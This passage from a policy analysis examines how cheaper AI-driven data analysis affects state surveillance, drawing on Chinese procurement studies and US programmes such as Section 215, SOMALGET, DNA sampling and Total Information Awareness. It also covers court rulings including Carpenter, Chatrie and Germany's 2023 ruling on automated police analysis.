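Collecting more data also brings diminishing returns. The formula treats all records as equally promising, but an agency usually starts with the best ones. Once it has a person's calls, travel and bank records, another source is likely to add less. Defense One's *The US Intelligence Community Is Caught in a Collector's Trap* (2020) argues more broadly that the world's data grow geometrically while spies, listening posts and satellites grow only linearly, so agencies collect a shrinking share of what exists. It describes an intelligence enterprise that costs around $80 billion a year and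 treats information and intelligence as nearly the same thing. The article makes a case that this is wasteful, but does not show that agencies will stop collecting.

Someone has to clean each new dataset, control access to it and check the flags it produces. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) finds it unclear whether AI has significantly cut what China spends on domestic security. A Taiwanese institute put that spending at 1.33 trillion yuan for 2019, more than the official military budget.

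Finally, a model may be able to infer data that an agency would otherwise have to collect. If it can work out someone's city and profession from their posts, as the system built by Lermen and colleagues often did, a separate register of both is worth less. Nobody knows how often this will reduce demand for such data. Inferences contain errors, and the obvious way to check them is to obtain the real records.

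### How politics changes the calculation

Two terms in the formula, v and L, depend heavily on politics. A government that fears an uprising highly values a lead about the organisers, which raises v. Weak courts and a controlled press keep L low.

Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model the contest between an authoritarian government and its opponents as a game. The government chooses a level of preventive repression, r, which includes surveillance and censorship meant to stop opponents before they can organise. The opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the opposition early, and G(p) is the chance that an opposition it failed to stop brings it down. The government therefore falls with probability

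(1 − S(r)) × G(p)

Better technology makes effort easier for both sides. The government represses more when it expects more opposition, and the prospect of repression makes the opposition try less. In the model, better technology therefore always increases preventive repression. This holds even for a technology that helps only the opposition, because the government anticipates the threat and represses more in response.

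In a worked example by Dragu and Lupu, better technology first raises the government's chance of falling and then lowers it. They set S(r) = r and G(p) = p, with costs of r²/2t and p²/2t. The solution is r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), so the government's chance of falling is t/(1 + t²)². This chance peaks at about 32% when t is 0.58, then drops to 25% at t = 1 and 8% at t = 2. Over the same three values of t, repression rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 0.8.

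Dragu and Lupu add that legal constraints should have the opposite effect to technology, making repression harder and so reducing it. L in the formula represents this effect. Their model is theoretical and covers autocracies, with no elections or independent courts. For democracies, it offers only a plausible suggestion that legal constraints must get stronger as analysis gets cheaper to restrain the state as much as before.

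The best evidence on what officials buy comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with about 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies had given to facial-recognition firms. They compared each prefecture, a unit of local government, with itself over time, while allowing for national trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by more than 0.40.

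Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might cause both unrest and AI purchases. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest predicted from local weather combined with whether protests were under way elsewhere in China that day. The effect on AI purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

They also tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in places where the police had already bought a lot of AI. A police stock of AI one standard deviation larger cut the weather's effect by a quarter, and a larger joint stock of AI and cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. These results support the formula's main assumption that footage becomes much more valuable once someone can analyse it.

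The evidence on suppression is weaker than the evidence on buying. Weather is close to random, but a police force's stock of AI is not, and forces that bought more may have differed in other ways. The one-quarter reduction is statistically significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version of the analysis, though it is more significant with some other controls. Beraja and colleagues also caution that AI is not the main source of China's political stability.

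Local unrest led Chinese police to sign new contracts within about three months, and this speed is probably the study's most useful finding for an analyst. The study covers only one country, so it cannot show that a democracy would be slower. Within two years of a first security contract that followed unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and some were for commercial customers. Officials who care mainly about industry may therefore support police surveillance too.

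Repression can also spoil the data it produces. People who fear punishment avoid sensitive topics or write in code, so the data contain few examples of the speech a model is supposed to detect. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts 2023) discusses how this affects AI in both autocracies and democracies. Eddie Yang, the political scientist who co-wrote that paper, has tested the idea on Chinese censorship. Farrell (2023) describes the experiment in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a real company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. Adding more censored posts to the training data barely improved the results, while adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved them significantly. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*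 reports that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises.

Encyclopedias show a similar distortion. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained language software on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia, and separately on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The software associated concepts such as democracy and collective action with very different adjectives depending on which encyclopedia it was trained on. The censored material is also much easier to obtain in quantity, because Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia has 1.3 million, according to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024).

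An autocracy may therefore gain more from training on foreign posts than on additional domestic ones. Law considers foreign data only a partial solution, because political slang inside China differs from what people write abroad, and censors still have to judge ambiguous cases. He advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that they do not supply examples of coded language.

The findings on facial recognition and on censorship are fairly easy to reconcile, because people can guard what they say more easily than they can change their faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a similar distinction between confirming a known suspect's identity, which AI does well, and searching millions of people for unknown threats, which it does badly. An autocracy should therefore get more from data on faces, movements and contacts than from what its citizens say in public.

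Anastasopoulos and Lian are more sceptical than Beraja and colleagues that surveillance prevents unrest. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' COVID health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest, and anger at such controls contributed to the nationwide demonstrations later that year. Beraja and colleagues' contract study ends before these events and covers mostly routine local unrest, so AI may well reduce small protests but fail to prevent nationwide ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better AI cannot eliminate the problem of false alarms, which seems too strong where an agency can check its flags against independent records.

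A country's regime type is only a rough guide to L. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected large differences between democracies and autocracies but found many of the same features in both, including administrative data reused for law enforcement and human checks that staff did not carry out properly. They chose systems with enough public documentation in English, so the comparison cannot show how common these features are. But it suggests estimating L separately for each programme, since a security agency in a democracy may run a system that no outside body reviews.

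## Comparing with earlier advances in data analysis

If cheaper analysis makes more data worth having, earlier advances should have led agencies to collect more. Some did, but the increase usually followed an attack, a riot or a change of government, so it is hard to tell how much the technology contributed.

### How to use a historical case

An analyst should date the capability, the trigger event and the rule change separately. The useful date for the capability is when an agency began using it routinely, which can be years after engineers first showed it worked. If a rule changed ten years after routine use began but six weeks after an attack, the attack explains the timing, though the capability may still explain why officials chose one response over another.

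The practice also needs its own date, because agencies often start collecting data before any law or court order covers it. Rules tend to loosen after attacks and tighten after scandals, so one programme may have two triggers.

Nobody can observe what the state would have done without the capability. But an earlier crisis of the same kind, from before the technology existed, gives some idea of what a crisis does by itself, and an agency that had the technology but faced no crisis does the same for the technology.

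Cases where a new tool changed no law are easy to miss because few people write about them. An analyst who studies only the famous scandals will conclude that every new capability produces a new rule.

### The Army's computer files and the Privacy Act

In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, revealed in the *Washington Monthly* that the US Army was watching political protest at home. The programme was known as CONUS Intel, short for "continental United States intelligence". It had over 1,000 investigators and kept files on groups from the Ku Klux Klan to Women's Strike for Peace, according to the reference website Today in Civil Liberties History. Later accounts put the number of agents at about 1,500.

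The fullest description of the files is the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), which the subcommittee's staff wrote from surviving print-outs. The staff called their evidence fragmentary, but guessed that the Army had reasonably current files on at least 100,000 civilians with no ties to the armed forces.

The Army had a serious reason to want information. Riots in Newark and Detroit in the summer of 1967 had brought troops into the streets, and by April 1968 planners thought they might have to send 10,000 soldiers into each of 25 cities at once. Their commanders would need to know the streets, the local officials and the likely trouble spots. But the Army's files also recorded that one person sat on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union and that a college dean opposed the war. Some contained details of people's finances, sex lives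 and psychiatric histories.

Four Army and joint commands set up computer files on civilians in late 1967 and early 1968 without authorisation from any civilian official. One surviving print-out dates from 9 April 1968, two months before the Pentagon's first general order on civil disturbances. The political appointees responsible for the Army later admitted they had not known about the data banks until after Pyle's article appeared.

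The Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights traced the monitoring back to the eve of the Second World War, so the dates do not support the idea that computers caused it. *Spies Among Us*, in The American Scholar, reports that the Army kept more than 450,000 index cards on dissidents during the First World War. Some people probably had several cards, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 100,000 civilians of 1972, but a war was clearly enough to produce a very large file without computers.

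Computers made the records easier to search, copy and connect. At least two of the Army's data banks could cross-reference people, organisations and incidents. The Church Committee (1976), the Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, found that the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, and used them to build a computerised index of nearly 1.5 million names. On average, each opened letter added about six names that the CIA could search.

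None of this made the Army's files useful. The subcommittee's staff picked 100 well-known Americans from one command's computer and found only 22 of them in another's, because each command had decided for itself what to store. The Army's own general counsel called the files "the most worthless damn things I had ever seen". They failed because nobody had checked or merged what agents sent in, or judged whether it was relevant. A language model can do at least some of that work, so the Army's failure is less reassuring today than it was in 1972.

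The Defense Department ordered its units to destroy the files and issued directives against further monitoring. Congress did not pass the Privacy Act until December 1974, almost five years after Pyle's article. The act requires federal agencies to announce what systems of records they keep, lets people see and correct their own files, and restricts sharing. One clause, which closely fits the Army case, bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person permits it or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity.

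Several things besides the Army scandal led to the act. A government advisory committee had recommended rules for computerised records in 1973, and the Watergate scandal had made the abuse of government files a national issue. According to a history of surveillance policy published by the CIA, turnover in Congress also contributed, as younger and more liberal members replaced the "old guard" that had run intelligence oversight since the late 1940s. Computers probably had more influence on what the law covered than on when it passed.

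The act has large gaps. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their systems from its main duties, and any agency can share records for a "routine use" it has announced. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

### Phone records under Section 215

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. For more than four years it relied on presidential authorisations, renewed every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order that Snowden had leaked.

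Software for charting who calls whom already existed before 2001, so the September 11 attacks explain the timing far better than any advance in analysis. But the technology determined what kind of programme the NSA built. An analyst started from a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of being linked to terrorism. The database returned every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), then those numbers' contacts (the second hop), and then their contacts (the third).

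If every number has 100 contacts and none overlap, one seed number leads to 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. Real contacts overlap, so the true total is lower, but the third hop still accounts for nearly all of it.

In 2012 the court approved automated searching, which is closer to what AI now makes possible. David Medine, chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, told Congress that the NSA's database had begun running the searches itself, at intervals, on every approved seed (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). It put the results in a separate repository called the "corporate store", which therefore held the records of all calls within three hops of any approved number. The board recommended that analysts should need reasonable suspicion to search this store as well, and that the hops be cut from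 three to two, which in the example above would shrink the result a hundredfold. The NSA already held all the records, so automation exposed more people to analysis without any new collection.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), which had access to classified briefings and documents, could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board did find some value in the records, which gave investigators extra leads on the contacts of known suspects and could show that a foreign plot had no American connection, saving effort at urgent moments.

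Three of the five members wanted the programme to end. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not authorise it, and in June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with phone companies and let the NSA obtain those within two hops of an approved number. The NSA still received 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets, according to the government's transparency report.

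Just Security argues that the scale of the NSA's collection of Americans' information contributed to the end of the bulk programme. The NSA suspended the programme's replacement in early 2019, after phone companies had sent records that the agency had no right to receive, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020. A second report by the oversight board, from February 2020, found that the replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of them contained information that the FBI did not already have, and one of those led to a new investigation.

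A supporter could still defend the programme as insurance, even though those results look like a clear failure. If preventing a major attack is worth $10 billion, a programme that costs $25 million a year pays for itself by preventing one attack in 400 years, and four years of poor results cannot rule that out. The critics' better argument is that the programme largely duplicated what the FBI could learn by other means. If the FBI would have got the same lead anyway, the records add nothing, however much the lead is worth.

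Schneier and Cohn (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, complain that the security agencies have never published a full analysis of the costs and benefits of mass surveillance. The phone records come closest to an exception, because an outside board compiled the figures after a leak. An analyst should not expect similar figures for a programme that is still secret.

### Recording a whole country's calls

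SOMALGET, the NSA system that kept 30 days of nearly every mobile call in the Bahamas, was part of a larger programme called MYSTIC that began in 2009. SOMALGET also covered a second country and processed more than 100 million "call events" a day across the two, according to documents that The Intercept published in May 2014. The Bahamian government did not know about the collection, which the NSA appears to have carried out through wiretapping equipment that the Bahamas had allowed for legitimate investigations by the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

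According to a 2012 memo from the NSA's crime and narcotics division, metadata alone allowed only tentative conclusions, but the recordings let an analyst who identified a new suspect go back and hear what that person had said during the previous month, before anyone suspected them. The division used the system to look for drug traffickers and people smugglers, and one celebratory presentation described finding a man who had arranged marijuana shipments through the US mail.

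That is a modest success for a system that recorded an entire country. But the Bahamas, with fewer than 400,000 residents, was also a "test bed" for improvements. The memo's writer saw little reason why SOMALGET could not expand to more countries, given enough engineering, coordination and hardware, and did not list legal authority among these requirements. The NSA operated under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that permits bulk collection abroad without a judge's approval, so in practice access and equipment limited what it could collect.

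SOMALGET's analysts chose which calls to replay and listened to them, but by then other parts of the NSA could search speech by its content. RHINEHART, a system the agency introduced in 2004, let analysts search both incoming calls and months of stored ones for spoken words such as "detonator". Thomas Drake, a former NSA linguist who became a whistleblower, told The Intercept (2015) that after 2001 "there weren't enough ears" to listen to everything, and that even imperfect transcripts helped because he could search them.

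RHINEHART's successor, VoiceRT, was first used in Baghdad in 2006. It was designed to index a million recordings a day, about 1% of SOMALGET's later daily volume if a recording and a call event are roughly comparable. By 2013 a third system had replaced it. The technology worked best on clear speech, such as news broadcasts. In 2015 an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called transcribing ordinary phone conversations "super hard" and said "we are not very good at that".

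Transcription makes stored speech more valuable because analysts can search it for words instead of having to know whose calls to replay. In one of the NSA's examples, Persian-speaking analysts searched for "negotiations" or "America" and found an important call about the formation of a new Iraqi government.

The NSA could probably now afford to transcribe every call that SOMALGET collects, though this would be a large extra expense. If each of the system's 100 million daily call events were a two-minute conversation, they would total about 3.3 million hours a day. At Google's August 2026 prices, about 6 cents per hour of speech, transcribing them all would cost about $190,000 a day, or $70 million a year. By comparison, General Dynamics had an eight-year, $51 million contract to process MYSTIC and other data, or about $6.4 million a year.

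Transcripts also weaken limits on storage. A two-minute call takes up about 195 kilobytes as mobile-phone audio and perhaps 2 kilobytes as text. The space needed for 30 days of recordings could hold about eight years of transcripts. A retention rule that covers only the audio would miss most of what an agency wants to keep. The published documents do not show whether the NSA made or kept transcripts of Bahamian calls.

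No known rule changed as a result of this. The Intercept (2015) found no mention of speech recognition in the main official reviews that followed Snowden's leaks, and no clear sign that anyone in Congress had noticed it in the secret budget. The USA Freedom Act did not address speech recognition. About ten years earlier, Kim Taipale, who directs a research centre on technology policy, had tried to persuade policymakers that surveillance law did not deal adequately with speech recognition and similar tools. Medine would not say whether any programme had the capability, and said his board could publish only what the intelligence agencies agreed to declassify.

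The exposure of SOMALGET itself had little more effect. The Intercept (2014) reported that Bahamian officials asked Washington for an explanation and promised an inquiry. Earlier that year, President Barack Obama had limited the use of bulk intelligence to a list of purposes, but these included combating transnational crime, which left room for a system aimed at drug traffickers.

People also disagree about whether machine listening needs its own rules. Taipale argued that it could be less invasive than human listening, because people are more likely to abuse what they hear. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that people fear the consequences of surveillance, whoever or whatever is listening. Stanley's argument seems stronger when the machine decides whom to investigate, while Taipale's fits a system that discards most calls and keeps no record of them.

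Language models create a problem that keyword search did not. The five-year limit on keeping Americans' communications does not apply if a senior official finds in writing that they serve a foreign intelligence purpose. Just Security warns that a model could draft such justifications in enormous numbers. The official would still have to sign them, but a person approving thousands is not much of a check. The five-year limit would then apply to less and less of the data.

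### DNA databases and immigration detainees

Lawmakers acted long before the agencies did on DNA sampling. The FBI's national DNA database began operating in 1998, mainly with profiles of convicted offenders. Congress widened compulsory sampling several times, and in January 2006 it authorised the Justice Department to take DNA from anyone under federal arrest and from foreigners in federal detention, including people held only for immigration violations.

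For a border agency, the time an officer needed to swab a cheek, fill in the forms and send off the kit mattered more than the price of DNA sequencing. The well-known collapse in that price is the wrong measure of the ability to identify people by DNA, because it applies to reading a whole genome, while the FBI's database compares short repeated stretches at 20 places in the genome.

A Justice Department regulation that took effect in January 2009 required federal agencies to collect DNA samples, but let the Department of Homeland Security exempt immigration detainees if it lacked the resources. From 2010, the department exempted most of them. This is an unusually clear example of cost being the main limit on collection, because the exemption was explicitly for lack of resources.

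The Justice Department removed the exemption in April 2020, arguing that DNA collection had become a routine part of booking, much like fingerprinting. It expected about 748,000 more samples a year. The legal risk was also lower by then, because a 2013 Supreme Court decision had upheld DNA sampling of people arrested for serious crimes.

Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, in *Raiding the Genome* (2024), counted about 30,000 samples from Homeland Security in the years before the change, and more than 1.5 million profiles less than four years after it. In 2023 the FBI's director told Congress that the bureau was receiving about 92,000 samples a month, over ten times the historical volume, and that about 650,000 were waiting for analysis.

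That backlog resembles the FBI's backlog of unheard recordings in 2003. The collection mandate took effect before the FBI could analyse what it produced, and the bureau then asked for more money to catch up. Cheaper analysis can lead to more collection, but an agency may also seek new tools for cheaper analysis because an earlier rule change increased the amount of data collected.

Cheaper and more routine sampling made the 2020 change practical, but immigration policy determined its timing. The Trump administration proposed it in October 2019, after a year with a very high number of border crossings and a whistleblower complaint that border officials were ignoring the 2006 law. Partisan politics is a better explanation for the rule's introduction than for its survival, because President Joe Biden's administration kept it.

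Supporters argue that the samples can help officials link a detainee to an unsolved murder or rape before releasing the person. Critics answer that most immigration detention is civil, that the government keeps the sample after the person leaves, and that a DNA profile also reveals information about relatives. Both arguments depend partly on how many serious crimes the new profiles help to solve, which can't be determined from the number of profiles collected.

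Britain has shown that a state can reverse a policy of keeping people's DNA. Police in England and Wales could keep DNA from people who had been arrested but not convicted. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against this blanket retention in 2008. Parliament changed the law in 2012, and the authorities deleted more than 1.7 million profiles.

### Total Information Awareness

In early 2002 DARPA set up an office to develop software that could detect terrorist plots in travel, financial, medical and other records. It called the project Total Information Awareness. John Poindexter, who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, ran it. Press reports in November 2002 caused an outcry, and renaming the project Terrorism Information Awareness did not end the opposition. In July 2003 senators revealed that the same office planned an online market in which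 traders could bet on events such as terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned in August, and Congress cut off the project's funding at the end of September.

The law that imposed the ban also allowed work to continue on certain analysis tools for foreign intelligence, which it described in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two main components had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters under new names. These were the system meant to tie the tools together, renamed Basketball, and software to help analysts anticipate attacks, renamed Topsail.

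There is good evidence that parts of the research survived, but much less for the common claim that the NSA continued the whole project in secret. Harris traced particular tools, not a working database of Americans' purchases and medical records, which DARPA had never built. The bulk phone records did not grow out of Poindexter's office either, because the NSA had been collecting them since late 2001. That programme was already operational when Congress shut down Poindexter's research project, and most members knew nothing about it.

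### What the cases have in common

The table lists the expansion and the restriction of phone-record collection separately because they had different triggers. Each delay is the time from the trigger to the rule change.

| Case | Capability | Trigger | Rule changed | Delay | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army files | Computer indexes, 1967–68 | Exposure, January 1970 | Privacy Act, December 1974 | Almost 5 years | None, but wide exemptions |
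| Phone records: expansion | Bulk database, late 2001 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Presidential authorisation, 2001; court order, May 2006 | Weeks; over 4 years | Bulk collection ended in 2015 |
| Phone records: restriction | Automated searches, 2012 | Exposure, June 2013 | USA Freedom Act, June 2015 | 2 years | None; the replacement lapsed in 2020 |
| SOMALGET and transcription | Speech search, 2004; national recording by 2012 | Exposure, May 2014 | None known | – | – |
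| DNA of immigration detainees | Routine sampling, 2000s | Border crossings and whistleblower complaint, 2019 | Exemption removed, April 2020 | About a year | None in the United States |
| Total Information Awareness | Research project, 2002 | Press reports, November 2002 | Funding ban, September 2003 | 10 months | Some tools continued elsewhere |

In every case where a rule changed, something other than the capability determined the timing. Attacks and immigration politics led to expansion, and exposure led to restriction. An analyst who knows only that an agency has acquired a powerful new model can therefore predict something about what the agency will want, but very little about when it will get it.

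Agencies also acted ahead of public law in three of the five programmes. The Army had its computers before the Pentagon's order, the NSA collected phone records for more than four years before a court approved the programme under Section 215, and SOMALGET needed no new law. For DNA, the statute came 14 years before its full use. A permission that an agency has not yet used can matter as much as a bill in parliament, particularly if the agency says it lacks the staff or money to use it.

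Whether Congress restricts a programme seems to depend on whose data the agency holds. The three programmes that Congress curbed all threatened the privacy of American citizens, who could vote. SOMALGET recorded mostly foreigners and the DNA rule applies to immigrants, and neither exposure nor criticism led Congress to change the rules for either group. Other explanations are possible, such as the secrecy around foreign intelligence, but the difference is large enough to consider when estimating political opposition to a new programme.

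Poor results alone did not end any of these programmes. Evidence of low value helped reformers after a scandal had made people listen to them. The Army's files were close to useless for years before Pyle wrote about them, and the phone records were producing hardly any unique leads long before Snowden's leak.

All of this comes from five programmes in one country, so an analyst should give it little weight. Even if the programmes were a random sample, a pattern found in four cases out of four could hold in as few as 40% of cases overall. The sample is also far from random, because four of the five programmes are known in detail through a leak, a whistleblower or press reports. This makes exposure look more common and more powerful than it probably is. Adding the encryption disputes of the 1990s, the court rulings on phone location data or the limits on satellite imagery would enlarge the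 sample, but those cases are famous for the same reasons, and the programmes most useful for comparison may still be secret.

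## Finding the legal limits and how they move

In some of the earlier American programmes, an agency had the data and the tools but not the permission to use them, while in others it had permission but no money. Cheap analysis affects these situations very differently, so an analyst first has to work out which limit is constraining the agency.

### Which limit holds an agency back

The test is whether the agency would act differently without that limit, and its recent conduct usually gives some evidence.

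| Possible limit | Evidence that it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The agency has the data and tools but asks for a new statute or legal opinion | British intelligence services' request for looser rules on bulk personal datasets |
| Access | The agency has legal authority, but companies cannot or will not supply the data | Google's location records since July 2025 |
| Money | Powers go unused, or data pile up unread | DNA sampling of immigration detainees before 2020 |
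| Politics | Elected officials stop a project that is lawful and affordable | Total Information Awareness |

Officials' own explanations of what limits them may be misleading. Officials can ask a legislature to change the law, so they have a reason to blame it even when their real problem is a shortage of staff.

The binding limit can also change while the law stays the same. A geofence warrant orders a company to identify phones that were near a crime scene at a given time. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), so neither law nor money was holding the police back much. In July 2025 Google began storing these location records on users' own devices instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Access had therefore been the binding limit for almost a year when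 the Court tightened the law in June 2026.

### Equilibrium adjustment

In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2011) argues that American judges tighten the limits on searches when technology makes evidence much easier for the government to get, and loosen them when it makes evidence harder to get. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant from a judge to search. Kerr starts from an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Each new tool upsets the balance between them, and judges adjust the rules to restore it. Kerr compares judges to drivers who press the accelerator uphill and ease off downhill to keep a constant speed.

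The theory explains some rules that seem odd. Police need a warrant to search a house but not a car, because cars help criminals get away. They also need one to point a thermal imager at a home, because the device reveals what walls used to hide.

Kerr also argues that courts should wait until a technology has stabilised, because before then judges cannot know which rule would restore the old balance. This advice suits AI poorly because its prices and abilities change within months, so agencies could use several generations of models before any judge considered the technology stable.

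Slobogin (2011) objected that the theory does not fit some of the Court's statements. In the thermal-imager case, the majority suggested that police may look inside a home without a warrant if they use technology in "general public use". Under that principle, people lose protection as a device becomes common, which is the opposite of restoring a balance. The principle would cause a serious problem if judges applied it to language models, which ordinary people use every day.

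Another critic, the lawyer Scott Greenfield, asked whose balance the courts are preserving. *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr's new article* (Blackman, 2011) reproduces his argument that judges should weigh the police against citizens rather than against criminals, because innocent people also suffer searches that nobody hears about. He added that the balance is only what a handful of justices see. His first point is especially strong for bulk data, where nearly everyone in the records is innocent.

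Kerr has since become more confident. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes him as calling equilibrium adjustment "the Supreme Court's adopted methodology", a view he bases on a 2014 decision about searching phones and on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

### *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

In *Carpenter*, police investigating robberies ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records without a warrant. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they give to a business, such as a bank. The Court held that obtaining the records was still a search, because phone location reveals far more than cheques or dialled numbers and people can hardly avoid producing it. The justices left open whether police could obtain less than a week of records,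 or data on every phone in an area, without a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the decision did not consider collection for foreign affairs or national security.

*Chatrie* took up the first two of these questions. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant for a circle with a radius of 150 metres. Google first gave them an hour of data, without names, on the 19 users inside the circle. The officers picked nine and received two hours of movements for each, including trips outside the circle. They then picked three and received their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

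| | *Carpenter* | *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 metres |
| Readings per day | 101 on average | About 720 |
| Period | Seven days | Two hours |
| People covered | One known suspect | Everyone in the circle with the feature switched on |
| Warrant | No | Yes |

The Court held six to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the argument that two hours was too short to count, because the police could pick those hours from a record of everything. She also wrote that Chatrie had not given up his privacy by switching on a feature that Google repeatedly urged people to use. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result, but his reason was that the records were Chatrie's property.

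The decision may not help Chatrie. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and even if it was not, the evidence may still be admissible because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have found the second and third steps unlawful because the officers, not a judge, chose whom to look at more closely. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, a question the majority did not settle.

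Both rulings went in the direction that Kerr's theory implies, and Kagan cited the Court's earlier aim of preserving the degree of privacy that existed when the amendment was adopted. The theory is less useful for predicting where judges will draw the line, because it doesn't specify which earlier police ability they should use as the baseline. Gorsuch asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer tailing him for as long would not be. Little has changed if the baseline is the ability to tail one suspect, but if it is the ability to find out afterwards who was near a bank, the police can now do something that no number of officers could have done before.

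Bank records are harder for Kerr's theory to explain. The Court has let police obtain them without a warrant since 1976, although, as Alito pointed out, card payments can now reveal a person's doctors, donations and favourite bars. Kerr could answer that the adjustment has yet to come, but the theory is difficult to refute without a time limit for that adjustment. *Chatrie* came seven years after the robbery and ten years after Google's first geofence warrant. An analyst can reasonably use the theory to guess which way the law will move, but not when.

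Both decisions also concern how the state obtains data. Just Security reports that agencies read *Carpenter* as covering records they compel but not records they buy. Neither decision requires a new warrant when a police force runs a much better model on records it already holds.

### Germany's rule on analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on that last situation on 16 February 2023, in a case about police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse's police used a platform called hessenDATA, built on software from the American company Palantir, to link separate police databases and find connections between people. Hamburg had a similar law but had not yet used it. The court accepted that police can have good reasons for such analysis, but it ruled that the clauses allowing it for preventing future crimes were unconstitutional because they set far too low a threshold for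 using it. The court voided Hamburg's clause and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

The court relied on the right to informational self-determination, which gives people a say over how others use their personal data. It found that police intruded on this right by using data for purposes other than the one they had collected it for, and that the automated analysis intruded further because it could produce new knowledge about a person. The files covered witnesses and victims as well as suspects.

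The seriousness of the second intrusion depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method. If police may run open-ended searches for patterns across large datasets, the law must require a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as a person's life. If the law restricts the data and the method, a lower threshold can be enough. The judges noted that self-learning systems could make the intrusion particularly serious.

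If a rule covers only collection, police who obtained their files lawfully can replace a keyword search with a language model without raising a new legal issue. Under the German rule, that upgrade can make an existing law inadequate even though the police hold the same files. The legal limit therefore tightens as the tools improve. Somebody still has to learn of the upgrade and bring a case, which is much harder with a secret service than with a police force. Hesse rewrote its law that summer and kept the platform, so the ruling did not end this kind of policing.

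### The lapse of Section 702

The American dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is also about whether examining stored data is a separate intrusion. The law let intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted a certification with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the rules but not the individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Messages that Americans send to a target end up in the same databases, which the FBI can search for the Americans' names or email addresses without a warrant.

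On 11 June 2026, the day before the law was due to expire, the House of Representatives voted 218 to 198 against a short extension. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that only seven Democrats voted for the extension. Two years earlier, 147 House Democrats had voted to renew the law, according to a fact sheet from Jim Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee.

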